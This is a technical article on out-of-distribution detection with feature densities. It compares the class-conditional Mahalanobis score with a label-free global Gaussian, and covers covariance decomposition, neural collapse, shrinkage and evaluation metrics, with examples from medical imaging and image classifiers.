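# Marginal and class-conditional feature densities for out-of-distribution detection without class labels

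## What a feature density is and where class labels enter it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution. The task matters because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right shape, and its output for unfamiliar data can look ordinary. One common family of detectors leaves the network unchanged and fits a probability density to the internal activations that the training data produce. These detectors flag a new input if its activations are improbable under that density. The best-known detector in this family fits one density per class, so it needs class labels, which many tasks do not have.

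Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, for example, can record the same anatomy in several contrasts, and tissue that looks dark in a T1-weighted image may look bright in a T2-weighted one. *Test-Time Adaptable Neural Networks for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) trained a network on T1-weighted scans to outline fourteen brain structures. The study measured accuracy with the Dice score, which ranges from 0 for no overlap between the predicted and reference regions to 1 for an exact match. The network scored 0.876 on new T1-weighted scans from the same dataset but only 0.083 on T2-weighted scans. A network trained on T2-weighted scans scored 0.867 on such scans, so the images were usable. Randomly changing brightness and noise during training raised the score on T1-weighted scans from another site from 0.588 to 0.753, but did not improve the score on T2-weighted scans. In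 *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) show the same failure on two scans of a single patient.

A segmentation that bad is easy to spot if somebody looks at it, but other failures are harder to see. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures* that lung lesions do not form large connected regions, so a novice radiologist may miss a wrong outline.

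A model does not always fail on out-of-distribution inputs, though. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) ran a prostate segmentation model on scans from five hospitals other than its home hospital, where its Dice score was 0.93. The score fell to 0.18 at one hospital but was 0.89 at another. Training can also make a model robust to a particular shift. *A Learning Strategy for Contrast-agnostic MRI Segmentation* (2020) used synthetic contrasts in training and kept the mean Dice score at 0.83 or above on every contrast tested. That works for shifts anticipated before training, and a detector is meant to catch the others.

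### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

The T2-weighted scan contains only structures seen in training, but their appearance differs. This is called covariate shift, as opposed to semantic shift, where new classes appear. Some work restricts OOD detection to semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), for example, treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution on the grounds that a classifier ought to handle them. That convention would exclude the brain-scan failure, so "OOD" here covers both kinds of shift.

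Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines them in the usual way, by how similar the new classes are to the old ones, and similarly distinguishes small from large changes in input statistics. For the lung-lesion network of González and colleagues, colon and spleen scans are far-OOD, and chest scans from other collections are much nearer. There is no agreed boundary between near and far, so the labels are hard to compare across papers. Detection also depends on the kind of shift. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes distance-based detectors as generally good at detecting changes of context and poor at detecting semantic shift.

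An input can also have a low density without being OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes OOD inputs from outliers, which may lie in a sparse region of the training distribution. For example, a scan of a patient with rare but normal anatomy can receive the same score as a scan taken with the wrong protocol.

### From an input to a density score

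The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into features, meaning the vector of activations at a chosen layer. In a convolutional network the layer's output is at first a feature map: $C$ channels, each of them an $H \times W$ grid of numbers. With 512 channels on a 16-by-16 grid that makes 131,072 numbers per image, and a covariance matrix over them would have about 17 billion entries. The usual remedy is pooling, which replaces each channel by its mean:

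$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} A_{c,h,w},$$

where $A$ is the feature map and $z$ the resulting vector of length $C$. Erdil and colleagues pool in this way, as does *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), also in medical imaging. For text, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, average the activations over all tokens of the input.

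Averaging over the whole grid discards position, and a small odd patch in one corner barely changes the channel means. González and colleagues keep some of the layout by repeatedly averaging over small neighbourhoods until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain. They reduce the features this far because estimating a covariance is slow in high dimensions. In their timings, an estimate from 1,000 samples took 69 seconds with 10,000 dimensions and almost two hours with 20,000.

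Given a density $p(z)$ fitted to the training features, the anomaly score of an input is $-\log p(z)$, or anything that rises and falls with it. Higher means more anomalous. (Many papers report the negative of this and call it a confidence score.) The simplest density in several dimensions is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, for which

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \text{constant}.$$

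The quadratic expression $D^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) traces to a 1936 paper by Mahalanobis. It measures distance from the mean, with each direction scaled by the spread of the data along it. If two uncorrelated channels have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds $25/100 = 0.25$ to $D^2$ in the first channel and 25 in the second. For a single Gaussian, ranking inputs from lowest to highest $D^2$ is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest density.

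Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports a case much like the opening one, in which a tumour segmentation model trained on one MRI contrast, FLAIR, receives T2-weighted scans, and a density over images and masks flags them. The threshold was the median log-likelihood of the in-distribution test set, so it also flags half of those ordinary test scans.

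### AUROC and FPR95

Most experiments report two summary numbers. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting one half. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the fraction of correctly ordered test pairs estimates this probability. If two in-distribution inputs score 1 and 3 and two OOD inputs score 2 and 4, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set out in an early formulation of the task.

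FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. The name is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", with in-distribution as the positive class, as in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Some papers, including *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), make OOD the positive class instead. FPR95 then means the share of normal inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the score changes sign along with the labels.

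### The class-conditional detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the detector that serves as a baseline in nearly all later work. The detector uses a trained classifier with $K$ classes, without retraining it, and $N$ labelled training inputs, $N_c$ of which are in class $c$.

1. Run every training input through the network and keep its feature vector $z_i$ with its label $y_i$.
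2. Average the features of each class to get the class means, $\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance from all the remainders together: $\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top}$.
4. For a new input with features $z$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest: $s(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$.

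The matrix $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, shared by all classes. Only steps 2 and 3 require labels. A new input needs no label because step 4 evaluates every class.

Lee and colleagues motivate the Gaussians by a link to the softmax layer, the final step that turns a classifier's features into class probabilities. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ as a softmax of linear functions of $z$. The term $z^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}z$ cancels because it is the same for all classes, leaving weights $\Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_c$ and a constant for each class. A softmax classifier has this form, so Lee and colleagues suggest that its features "might also follow" such Gaussians.

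The class densities cannot be inferred from the classifier's output, however, because class probabilities depend only on the ratios between those densities. Multiplying every class density by the same function of $z$ leaves the output unchanged but can completely change the overall density, which OOD detection relies on. Better support comes from the empirical finding that assigning each test image to its nearest class mean matched the softmax layer's accuracy.

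With a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and street-view house numbers as OOD inputs, the plain four-step score reached an AUROC of 0.939. Despite this respectable AUROC, it accepted nearly half of the OOD images (an FPR95 of 45%). Adding a small perturbation of the input towards the nearest class mean and a weighted sum of scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 0.991 and cut the FPR95 to under 4%. But Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on a validation set of 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 OOD images. Because real OOD examples are rarely available in advance, they also tried adversarially perturbed training images as a substitute. A later paper's "Mahalanobis" baseline could be any of these versions, so it is worth checking which one was run.

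### The marginal density and the global Gaussian

The marginal density is the density of the features over all training inputs, with the class summed out:

$$p(z) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, p(z \mid y=c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the data. With Gaussian classes and a shared covariance this becomes a weighted sum of Gaussians, the form written out in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026).

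The class-conditional detector is already close to this density. Under equal class shares, $-2\log p(z)$ and the smallest squared distance differ, apart from a constant, by at most $2\log K$. For ten classes that is 4.6, whereas the squared distance of a typical training vector with 512 features is around 512 if the Gaussian model holds. The labelled and label-free methods therefore estimate much the same quantity. Labels help with the estimation by showing where each clump of data lies and how wide it is.

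Without labels, the simplest estimate is the global Gaussian, one mean and one covariance for all training features:

$$\mu_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i,\qquad \delta_i = z_i-\mu_0,\qquad \Sigma_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i\,\delta_i^{\top},$$

$$s_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Barkley and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma_0$, a standard way to keep its inverse stable. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call $s_0$ the marginal Mahalanobis distance. The global Gaussian is a single-peaked model of the marginal density, which itself has ten peaks when there are ten well-separated classes.

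The word "marginal" has a second use in this literature. Erdil and colleagues fit a one-dimensional density to each feature channel and call these densities marginal, which is correct in probability theory because the other channels have been integrated out. These densities also ignore the class, so they are marginal in both senses. From here on, "marginal" means only that a density ignores the class, and a density fitted to a single channel is called a per-channel density.

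### Three things "no class labels" can mean

Some experiments fit the density without class labels but use an encoder trained with them. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the global Gaussian competitive with the class-conditional score in most of their tests, but they used trained classifiers throughout. Training a classifier pushes the classes apart in feature space, so the labels shape the features before the density is fitted. Such results help show whether fitting the density requires labels, but they provide little evidence about encoders trained without labels.

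In other tasks, the labels apply to parts of the input rather than the whole. A segmentation dataset labels every pixel and a detection dataset labels boxes, but a single image may contain ten classes. Class-conditional densities can still be fitted at the finer level. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) shrinks the label map to the size of a late feature map and fits Gaussians by pixel class to the feature vectors at individual positions. González and colleagues ignore the pixel labels and fit one Gaussian to pooled features of image patches. Joham and colleagues also fit one Gaussian, but they use the reference masks to compute the features. These methods differ in the annotations a user needs, so calling them all "label-free" is misleading.

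Finally, the encoder may have been trained without classes, as in regression or in self-supervised learning, where the training signal comes from the data themselves. Results in this case vary widely. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, and the best reached a mean AUROC of 0.531. They note that features trained for regression are not organised around class boundaries, whereas those of image classifiers often are. Barkley and colleagues fitted a global Gaussian to features from the largest version they tested of DINOv3, a self-supervised image encoder, and obtained an AUROC of 0.970 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes.

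Results from one of these situations may therefore not hold in another, and sometimes they do not hold for a different encoder in the same situation. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, kept the in-distribution data fixed (ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs) and varied the encoder. For a rescaled version of the class-conditional score, FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets was 45.5% with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone and 25.3% with a larger one that was first trained on a bigger image collection.

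## What is lost when the labels are dropped

The marginal density is exactly the weighted sum of the class densities, so ignoring the class does not by itself distort it. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this sum as a detector. They fitted one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, as Lee and colleagues did, but scored each input by the logarithm of the summed densities rather than by the distance to the nearest class mean. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC averaged over six OOD datasets was 0.9323 with the sum and 0.9324 with the nearest mean. For CIFAR-100, it was 0.8267 and 0.8270. The choice made no practical difference in these experiments, but Morteza and Li prefer the sum because the nearest-mean score is not exactly a density.

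The sum of the class-conditional densities still requires labels to estimate each density. Without labels, the global Gaussian has to approximate this sum with a single peak, which is the main source of loss. A smaller loss is that a density that ignores the class cannot be used to check whether an input's features fit the class the network predicts for it.

### Splitting the covariance

The loss from the global Gaussian follows from the definitions of the two scores, without any assumption that the classes really are Gaussian. The total covariance $\Sigma_0$ of the training features is the sum of two parts:

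$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B,\qquad \Sigma_B = \sum_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^{\top}.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance from before, and $\Sigma_B$ is the between-class covariance, the spread of the class means around the overall mean. They add up to the total covariance because each deviation $z-\mu_0$ equals $(z-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-\mu_0)$. Multiplying this out and averaging gives the two covariances plus cross terms, which vanish because deviations from a class mean average to zero within the class.

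The between-class part, $\Sigma_B$, is built from the $K$ vectors $\mu_c-\mu_0$. Their weighted sum is zero, so at most $K-1$ of them are linearly independent, and $\Sigma_B$ has rank at most $K-1$.

To make the two scores easy to compare, we subtract the overall mean, rescale the features so that the within-class covariance becomes the identity matrix, and rotate the axes so that the between-class covariance becomes diagonal. In the new coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$, the between-class variance is $b_1,\dots,b_r$ along the first $r\le K-1$ axes and zero along the rest. None of these steps changes a Mahalanobis distance.

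In the last $d-r$ coordinates every class mean is zero, because the class means do not vary there. With $m_{cj}$ for coordinate $j$ of class mean $c$, the class-conditional score $s$ and the global score $s_0$ are

$$s(z)=\min_c\sum_{j=1}^{r}(u_j-m_{cj})^2+\sum_{j=r+1}^{d}u_j^2,$$

$$s_0(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{u_j^2}{1+b_j}+\sum_{j=r+1}^{d}u_j^2.$$

The last sum is the same in both scores, so dropping the labels changes nothing outside the span of the class means. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the second score from the first, which cancels this sum.

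Inside the span, the class-conditional score measures the distance to the nearest class mean. The global score measures the distance to the overall mean and divides each squared coordinate by $1+b_j$. If the classes lie far apart along a direction, $b_j$ is large, so the global score changes little along that direction.

### A two-class example

Suppose two equally common classes in two dimensions have means $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, and each has the identity matrix as its covariance. The between-class variance is $9$ along the first axis and $0$ along the second, so the total covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$. The table compares the two scores with the exact marginal density, given as $-2\log p$ without its constant so that all three columns are on the same scale.

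| Input | Nearest class mean | Exact marginal density | Global Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| $(0,0)$ | 9 | 9.0 | 0 |
| $(6,0)$ | 9 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| $(3,4)$ | 16 | 17.4 | 16.9 |

The point $(0,0)$ lies halfway between the classes, three standard deviations from each, where there is little training data. The global Gaussian peaks there, so it scores this point as more normal than a class mean.

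The point $(6,0)$ also lies three standard deviations beyond one of the classes. Its squared distance from the overall mean is 36, but the global score divides this by the overall variance of 10. Part of that variance comes from the gap between the classes, which the global Gaussian treats as ordinary variation.

The point $(3,4)$ deviates along the second axis, where the class means don't differ, so both scores count the deviation in full, as 16. The global score also includes 0.9 from the first axis, the same amount that a class mean receives.

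A threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs is about 6 for the nearest-mean score and about 5 for the global score. At these thresholds, the nearest-mean score flags $(0,0)$, $(6,0)$ and $(3,4)$, while the global score flags only $(3,4)$. The exact marginal density also flags all three, even though it ignores the class of the input, as the global score does. The global score's failure at $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$ is therefore due to its single peak.

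### Checking features against the predicted class

Even the exact marginal density does not show whether an input's features fit the predicted class. Suppose an input has features $(3,0)$ but the network assigns it to the class centred on $(-3,0)$. Its squared distance to the mean of the predicted class is 36, which is a clear warning, yet its marginal density is as high as that of any typical input. The usual class-conditional score does not detect this mismatch either, because it uses the nearest class mean regardless of the prediction.

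The loss is probably small for features from the last layer, because the network's prediction is a simple function of those features. Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the nearest mean classified test images about as accurately as the network did. A mismatch between the nearest class mean and the network's prediction is more plausible for features from an earlier layer, because later layers can still change the prediction.

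The distances to the class means also provide information beyond the smallest distance. *MahaVar* (2026) bases a score on the variance of an input's distances to all the class means. In the example above, the squared distances are 0 and 36 at a class mean but 9 and 9 at the midpoint, so the two kinds of input differ in the spread of their distances as well as in the smallest one. A detector trained without labels has no class means from which to compute these distances.

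### How many directions the labels affect

With 10 classes and 512 features, the two scores can differ in at most 9 of the 512 directions. Over the training data, each direction adds an average of 1 to both the global score and the distance to an input's own class mean. The directions that depend on labels therefore contribute about 9 to an average score of 512.

Kamoi and Kobayashi took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and separated the nine directions of largest total variance from the rest. A simple classifier using only those nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached 20.5%, so information about the classes is concentrated in the nine directions. The global Gaussian detected street-view house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939 with or without these directions, and the class-conditional score also reached 0.939. However, house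 numbers look quite unlike the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and an OOD input that resembles a mixture of known classes may deviate mainly in the nine directions.

A small share of the directions can still decide the outcome if the OOD inputs lie in the wrong place. Morteza and Li ran a simulation that happens to show this. They gave every class an identity covariance in 512 dimensions, placed the class means at distance 10 from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions, and centred the OOD inputs on the origin. They tested only the score that uses the class means. Applying the formulas above to their design, and treating the scores as normally distributed, gives these approximate AUROCs:

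| Classes | Nearest class mean | Global Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

With 10 classes, the global Gaussian performs close to chance. With 100 classes, it performs far worse than chance because it ranks most OOD inputs as more normal than the training data. The class means vary in 99 directions. Training inputs score 99 on average in those directions, while OOD inputs, which lie near the centre, score about 50. Real OOD features do not necessarily cluster near the centre, but classifier training does not rule this out.

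The number of affected directions grows with the number of classes until it reaches the number of features. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a network with 2,048 features still has at least 1,049 directions in which the class means are all zero, but one with 768 features may have none, in which case the shared term disappears. Even then, the two scores respond in much the same way along any axis where $b_j$ is small, so that the global score divides by a number close to 1, and the class means are close to zero.

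In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared OOD detection in the feature directions that best separate the ImageNet classes with detection in the remaining directions. They first rescaled the features to give an identity within-class covariance, then found the class-separating directions. They measured distance to the nearest class mean in those directions and distance to the overall mean in the rest. The AUROCs below are averages over six OOD datasets.

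| Network | Remaining directions only | Both parts combined | Class-conditional Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2,048 features | 0.866 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Vision transformer, 768 features | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.943 |

For ResNet-50, a score using only the remaining directions did as well as the full class-conditional score. This part of the score does not use class means, though finding the directions required labels. For the transformer, Chen and colleagues set the boundary at 500 directions, so the other 268 probably still contain some differences between classes, which makes the result a less clean test of the shared term.

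The averages also hide differences between datasets. The part based on class means worked better on two datasets of scenes and one of plants and animals, while the remaining directions worked better on textures and two datasets of assorted objects. A comparison on only one of these groups would therefore give a misleading idea of what labels contribute.

Across ImageNet models, Janiak and colleagues found that the success of the global score correlated mainly with the shape of the total and between-class covariances. The success of the relative Mahalanobis distance correlated most strongly with the within-class covariance, and the ordinary class-conditional score fell in between. The global score's link to the between-class covariance fits the formulas, in which that score divides by $1+b_j$. But the formulas do not explain the whole ordering, because $b_j$ also enters the relative distance,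 which subtracts the global score. A correlation across models also cannot show that the between-class spread caused the differences.

### When the features collapse onto the class means

The derivation does not determine how much the features vary in each direction, and training can change this drastically. Late in classifier training, the features of each class may contract to nearly a single point (neural collapse), so that almost all the variance lies in the span of the class means.

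Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied an especially strong form of this in networks trained on a single visual domain, such as microscope images of tissue or satellite photographs. All the classes in such a dataset share the same sensor or style. Features that would distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene don't help to tell one tissue from another, so training does not favor keeping them. For a linear model, Yang and colleagues show that an optimal solution can discard these directions entirely, because they carry no information about the label and only add to the penalty on large weights.

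They trained ResNet-50 networks with 2,048 features on eight such datasets, holding out about a third of the classes. To measure collapse, they used the effective rank, roughly the number of directions among which the variance is spread. (A covariance with equal variance in five directions and none elsewhere has an effective rank of 5.) On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes.

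| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Within-class share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% |
| Fashion | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% |

The features for the first five datasets have clearly collapsed onto the class means, with at least 92% of their variance between classes. The yoga network also has a low effective rank, but most of its variance is within classes, so a low rank alone does not prove collapse. The waste and rock photographs differ a great deal within each class, and their networks' features vary along many more directions.

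Inside the span of the class means, collapse makes the class-conditional score more sensitive, because that score measures distance in units of the within-class spread, which is now tiny. A point midway between two classes is therefore very far from both. Collapse also makes $b_j$ very large there, and because the global score divides by $1+b_j$, it loses nearly all the information about where an input lies relative to the individual classes.

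Under complete collapse, every training input lies at its class mean. If the class means span $K-1$ directions, those directions give an input from class $c$ a global score of $1/\pi_c-1$, where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training data. When the classes are equally common, every training input scores $K-1$, while the centre, which contains no training data, scores 0. When the shares are unequal, the global Gaussian also tends to flag ordinary members of rare classes. For example, with ten classes, one making up 1% of the data and the others 11% each, the rare class scores 99 and the others about 8. The exact marginal density also gives rare classes a higher score, but the difference here would be only $2\log 11$, or about 5.

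Outside the span, collapse affects both scores in the same way, since they share that term. Small variance alone does not prevent detection, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by it. But the network may also suppress these directions for OOD inputs, leaving no difference to detect. Yang and colleagues add that the usual stabilisation of the covariance, which adds $\lambda$ times the identity matrix, limits how much this rescaling can recover. A deviation with squared length $q$ outside the span then contributes at most $q/\lambda$ to the squared distance, which is a negligible 0.1 for $q=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.01$.

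Their measurements suggest that the suppression is usually incomplete. On the six datasets with low effective rank, OOD inputs had more energy than in-distribution inputs outside the main directions in 28 of 30 dataset splits. The class-conditional score also detected images from other domains well on several collapsed networks, with an AUROC of 0.992 for kidney tissue and 0.963 for colon tissue. On the rock network, which had barely collapsed, it reached only 0.846. But the rock dataset has about 1,250 training images, too few to estimate a covariance of 2,048 features without stabilisation, so this comparison is not a fair test of collapse.

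An intervention by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence. They retrained the networks to also predict features of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on many domains, after removing the directions that separate the classes. This raised the average AUROC of the class-conditional score from 0.912 to 0.956 for images from other domains and from 0.724 to 0.776 for held-out classes of the same domain. The networks' original features had therefore been limiting detection even when labels were available to fit the density. The additional task both spreads out the variance and brings in knowledge from DINOv2, so the gain can't be attributed to the geometry alone.

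*Don't Collapse Your Features* instead tests the effect of tighter clusters, by adding a training penalty on the distance between features and their class mean. The penalty lowered the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.948 to 0.937, even though classification accuracy improved. The difference is small, and the detector also included a component trained on real OOD images, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

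Yang and colleagues also report results for both the class-conditional score and a score called "whitening", which they equate with a Mahalanobis distance based on the total covariance. For held-out classes, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by less than 0.025 on each of the eight datasets. For images from other domains, they differed by less than 0.015 on every dataset except yoga, where the class-conditional score had 0.859 and whitening had 0.803, but both varied by more than 0.2 between splits. The description specifies the covariance but not the mean, so "whitening" may measure distances from class means rather than use the global Gaussian. Either way, close agreement is expected from the shared term, because with at most 67 classes the two covariances can differ in no more than 66 of the 2,048 feature directions.

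## Fitting one Gaussian to all training features

Fitting a global Gaussian requires a trained network and its training inputs, but not their labels. The procedure for $N$ training inputs is as follows.

1. Choose a layer whose activations will serve as the features.
2. Run every training input through the network and pool the layer's output into a vector $z_i$ of $d$ numbers.
3. Optionally, divide each vector by its length $\lVert z_i\rVert$, which keeps only its direction.
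4. Compute the mean $\mu_0$ and the covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all the vectors.
5. Regularise the covariance, which means replacing it with a similar matrix $\tilde\Sigma_0$ that has no eigenvalues near zero.
6. Invert $\tilde\Sigma_0$ once and store the result.
7. Prepare the features $z$ of a new input in the same way and compute its score, $(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\tilde\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$.

The layer, pooling and normalisation determine which differences between inputs the features preserve, while the covariance and its regularisation determine how heavily each difference is weighted.

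The features usually come from the last layer before the output, but training may have removed information from that layer that the task does not need. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that intermediate layers improve the OOD signal in deeper networks, and averages the distances from several blocks. In *MM++*, Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) instead join the features of the last layer and an intermediate layer into one vector and fit a single covariance to it. This can flag an input whose features look normal in each layer but rarely occur together, which an average of separate distances would miss. Neither method needs the OOD examples that Lee and colleagues used to weight their layers.

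Joining layers or pooling less makes the feature vector longer, and longer vectors need more training data because the covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries. That is 131,328 entries for 512 features and about 2.1 million for 2,048.

### Inverting the covariance

The effect of the inverse is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of the covariance, the uncorrelated directions in which the training features vary. If $y_j$ is an input's deviation from the mean along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training features there, then without regularisation

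$$s_0(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A direction with a variance of 0.0001 therefore gets 10,000 times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1. If the small variance is accurate, this weighting makes the score sensitive to deviations that never occur in training. But estimates of the smallest variances tend to be too low when the sample is small, as Hossain and colleagues point out, and the score then magnifies noise.

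If there are no more training inputs than features, the variance is exactly zero in some directions and the covariance has no inverse. The same happens if a channel has the same value for every training input. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance often lacks full rank and uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and ignores the other directions. This is an odd choice for OOD detection, because if a channel is zero for all training inputs and large for a new one, the pseudo-inverse gives that difference no weight. It also does nothing about variances that are tiny but not zero.

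Shrinkage addresses both problems by mixing the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\tilde\Sigma_0=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_0+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}{d}\,I.$$

The fraction $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0/d$ is the average variance. If it equals 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the variance of a direction rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101, so the direction's weight falls from 10,000 to 99. At $\alpha=1$ every direction has the same weight, and the score ranks inputs by Euclidean distance from the mean.

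In 2004, Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that uses only the training features to estimate the $\alpha$ that minimizes the expected squared error in the covariance. The formula requires no tuning, but minimizing this error is not the same as optimizing OOD detection. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) uses the formula to fit a global Gaussian.

Barkley and colleagues add a fixed multiple of the identity, which is simpler, but the right amount depends on the scale of the features. After length normalisation, the variances of 768 features add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.0013. A constant of 0.01, which may have been harmless before normalisation, is then more than seven times the average variance.

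Hossain and colleagues tested how the method of inverting the covariance matrix affects OOD detection. They joined features from two layers of a vision transformer, took a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes as the training data, and used artificially corrupted photographs as OOD inputs. Replacing the pseudo-inverse with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.761 to 0.844 and cut the FPR95 from 71.3% to 53.8%. A detector using only the last layer had reached an AUROC of 0.749, so joining the layers helped little until shrinkage stabilised the covariance.

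*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a similar problem in recognising text requests that a dialogue system does not support. With five training examples per class, detection was poor when the covariance was estimated from only 60 examples. The detectors in both studies used class labels. Scoring with the global Gaussian also requires inverting an estimated covariance, so shrinkage should help too, but neither study shows by how much.

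### Recognising an ill-conditioned covariance

The condition number is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the smallest. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so with a condition number in the tens of millions, rounding errors alone can distort the inverse. A negative squared distance shows that this has happened. Double precision fixes the rounding errors but not a covariance estimated from too little data.

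A better check for too little data uses in-distribution inputs that played no part in the fit. Without regularisation, the training inputs have an average score of exactly $d$, whatever their distribution. For new inputs from the same Gaussian distribution, the average is about $d/(1-d/N)$. With 2,000 features, this gives:

| Training inputs | Average training score | Expected average for new normal inputs |
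|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,000 | 10,044 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,336 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,223 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,083 |

With 5,000 training inputs, a threshold that accepts 95% of the training scores would reject almost every new normal input. The threshold should therefore be set using held-out data.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) demonstrated this gap in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They drew training and test points from one Gaussian with 2,000 uncorrelated features and fitted a single Gaussian to the training points, so the simulation applies directly to the global score. With 5,000 training points, an OOD input needed a Mahalanobis distance (not squared) above 62 to stand out from normal test points. With 20,000, a distance of 50 was enough. If the covariance were known exactly, normal points would lie at about 45.

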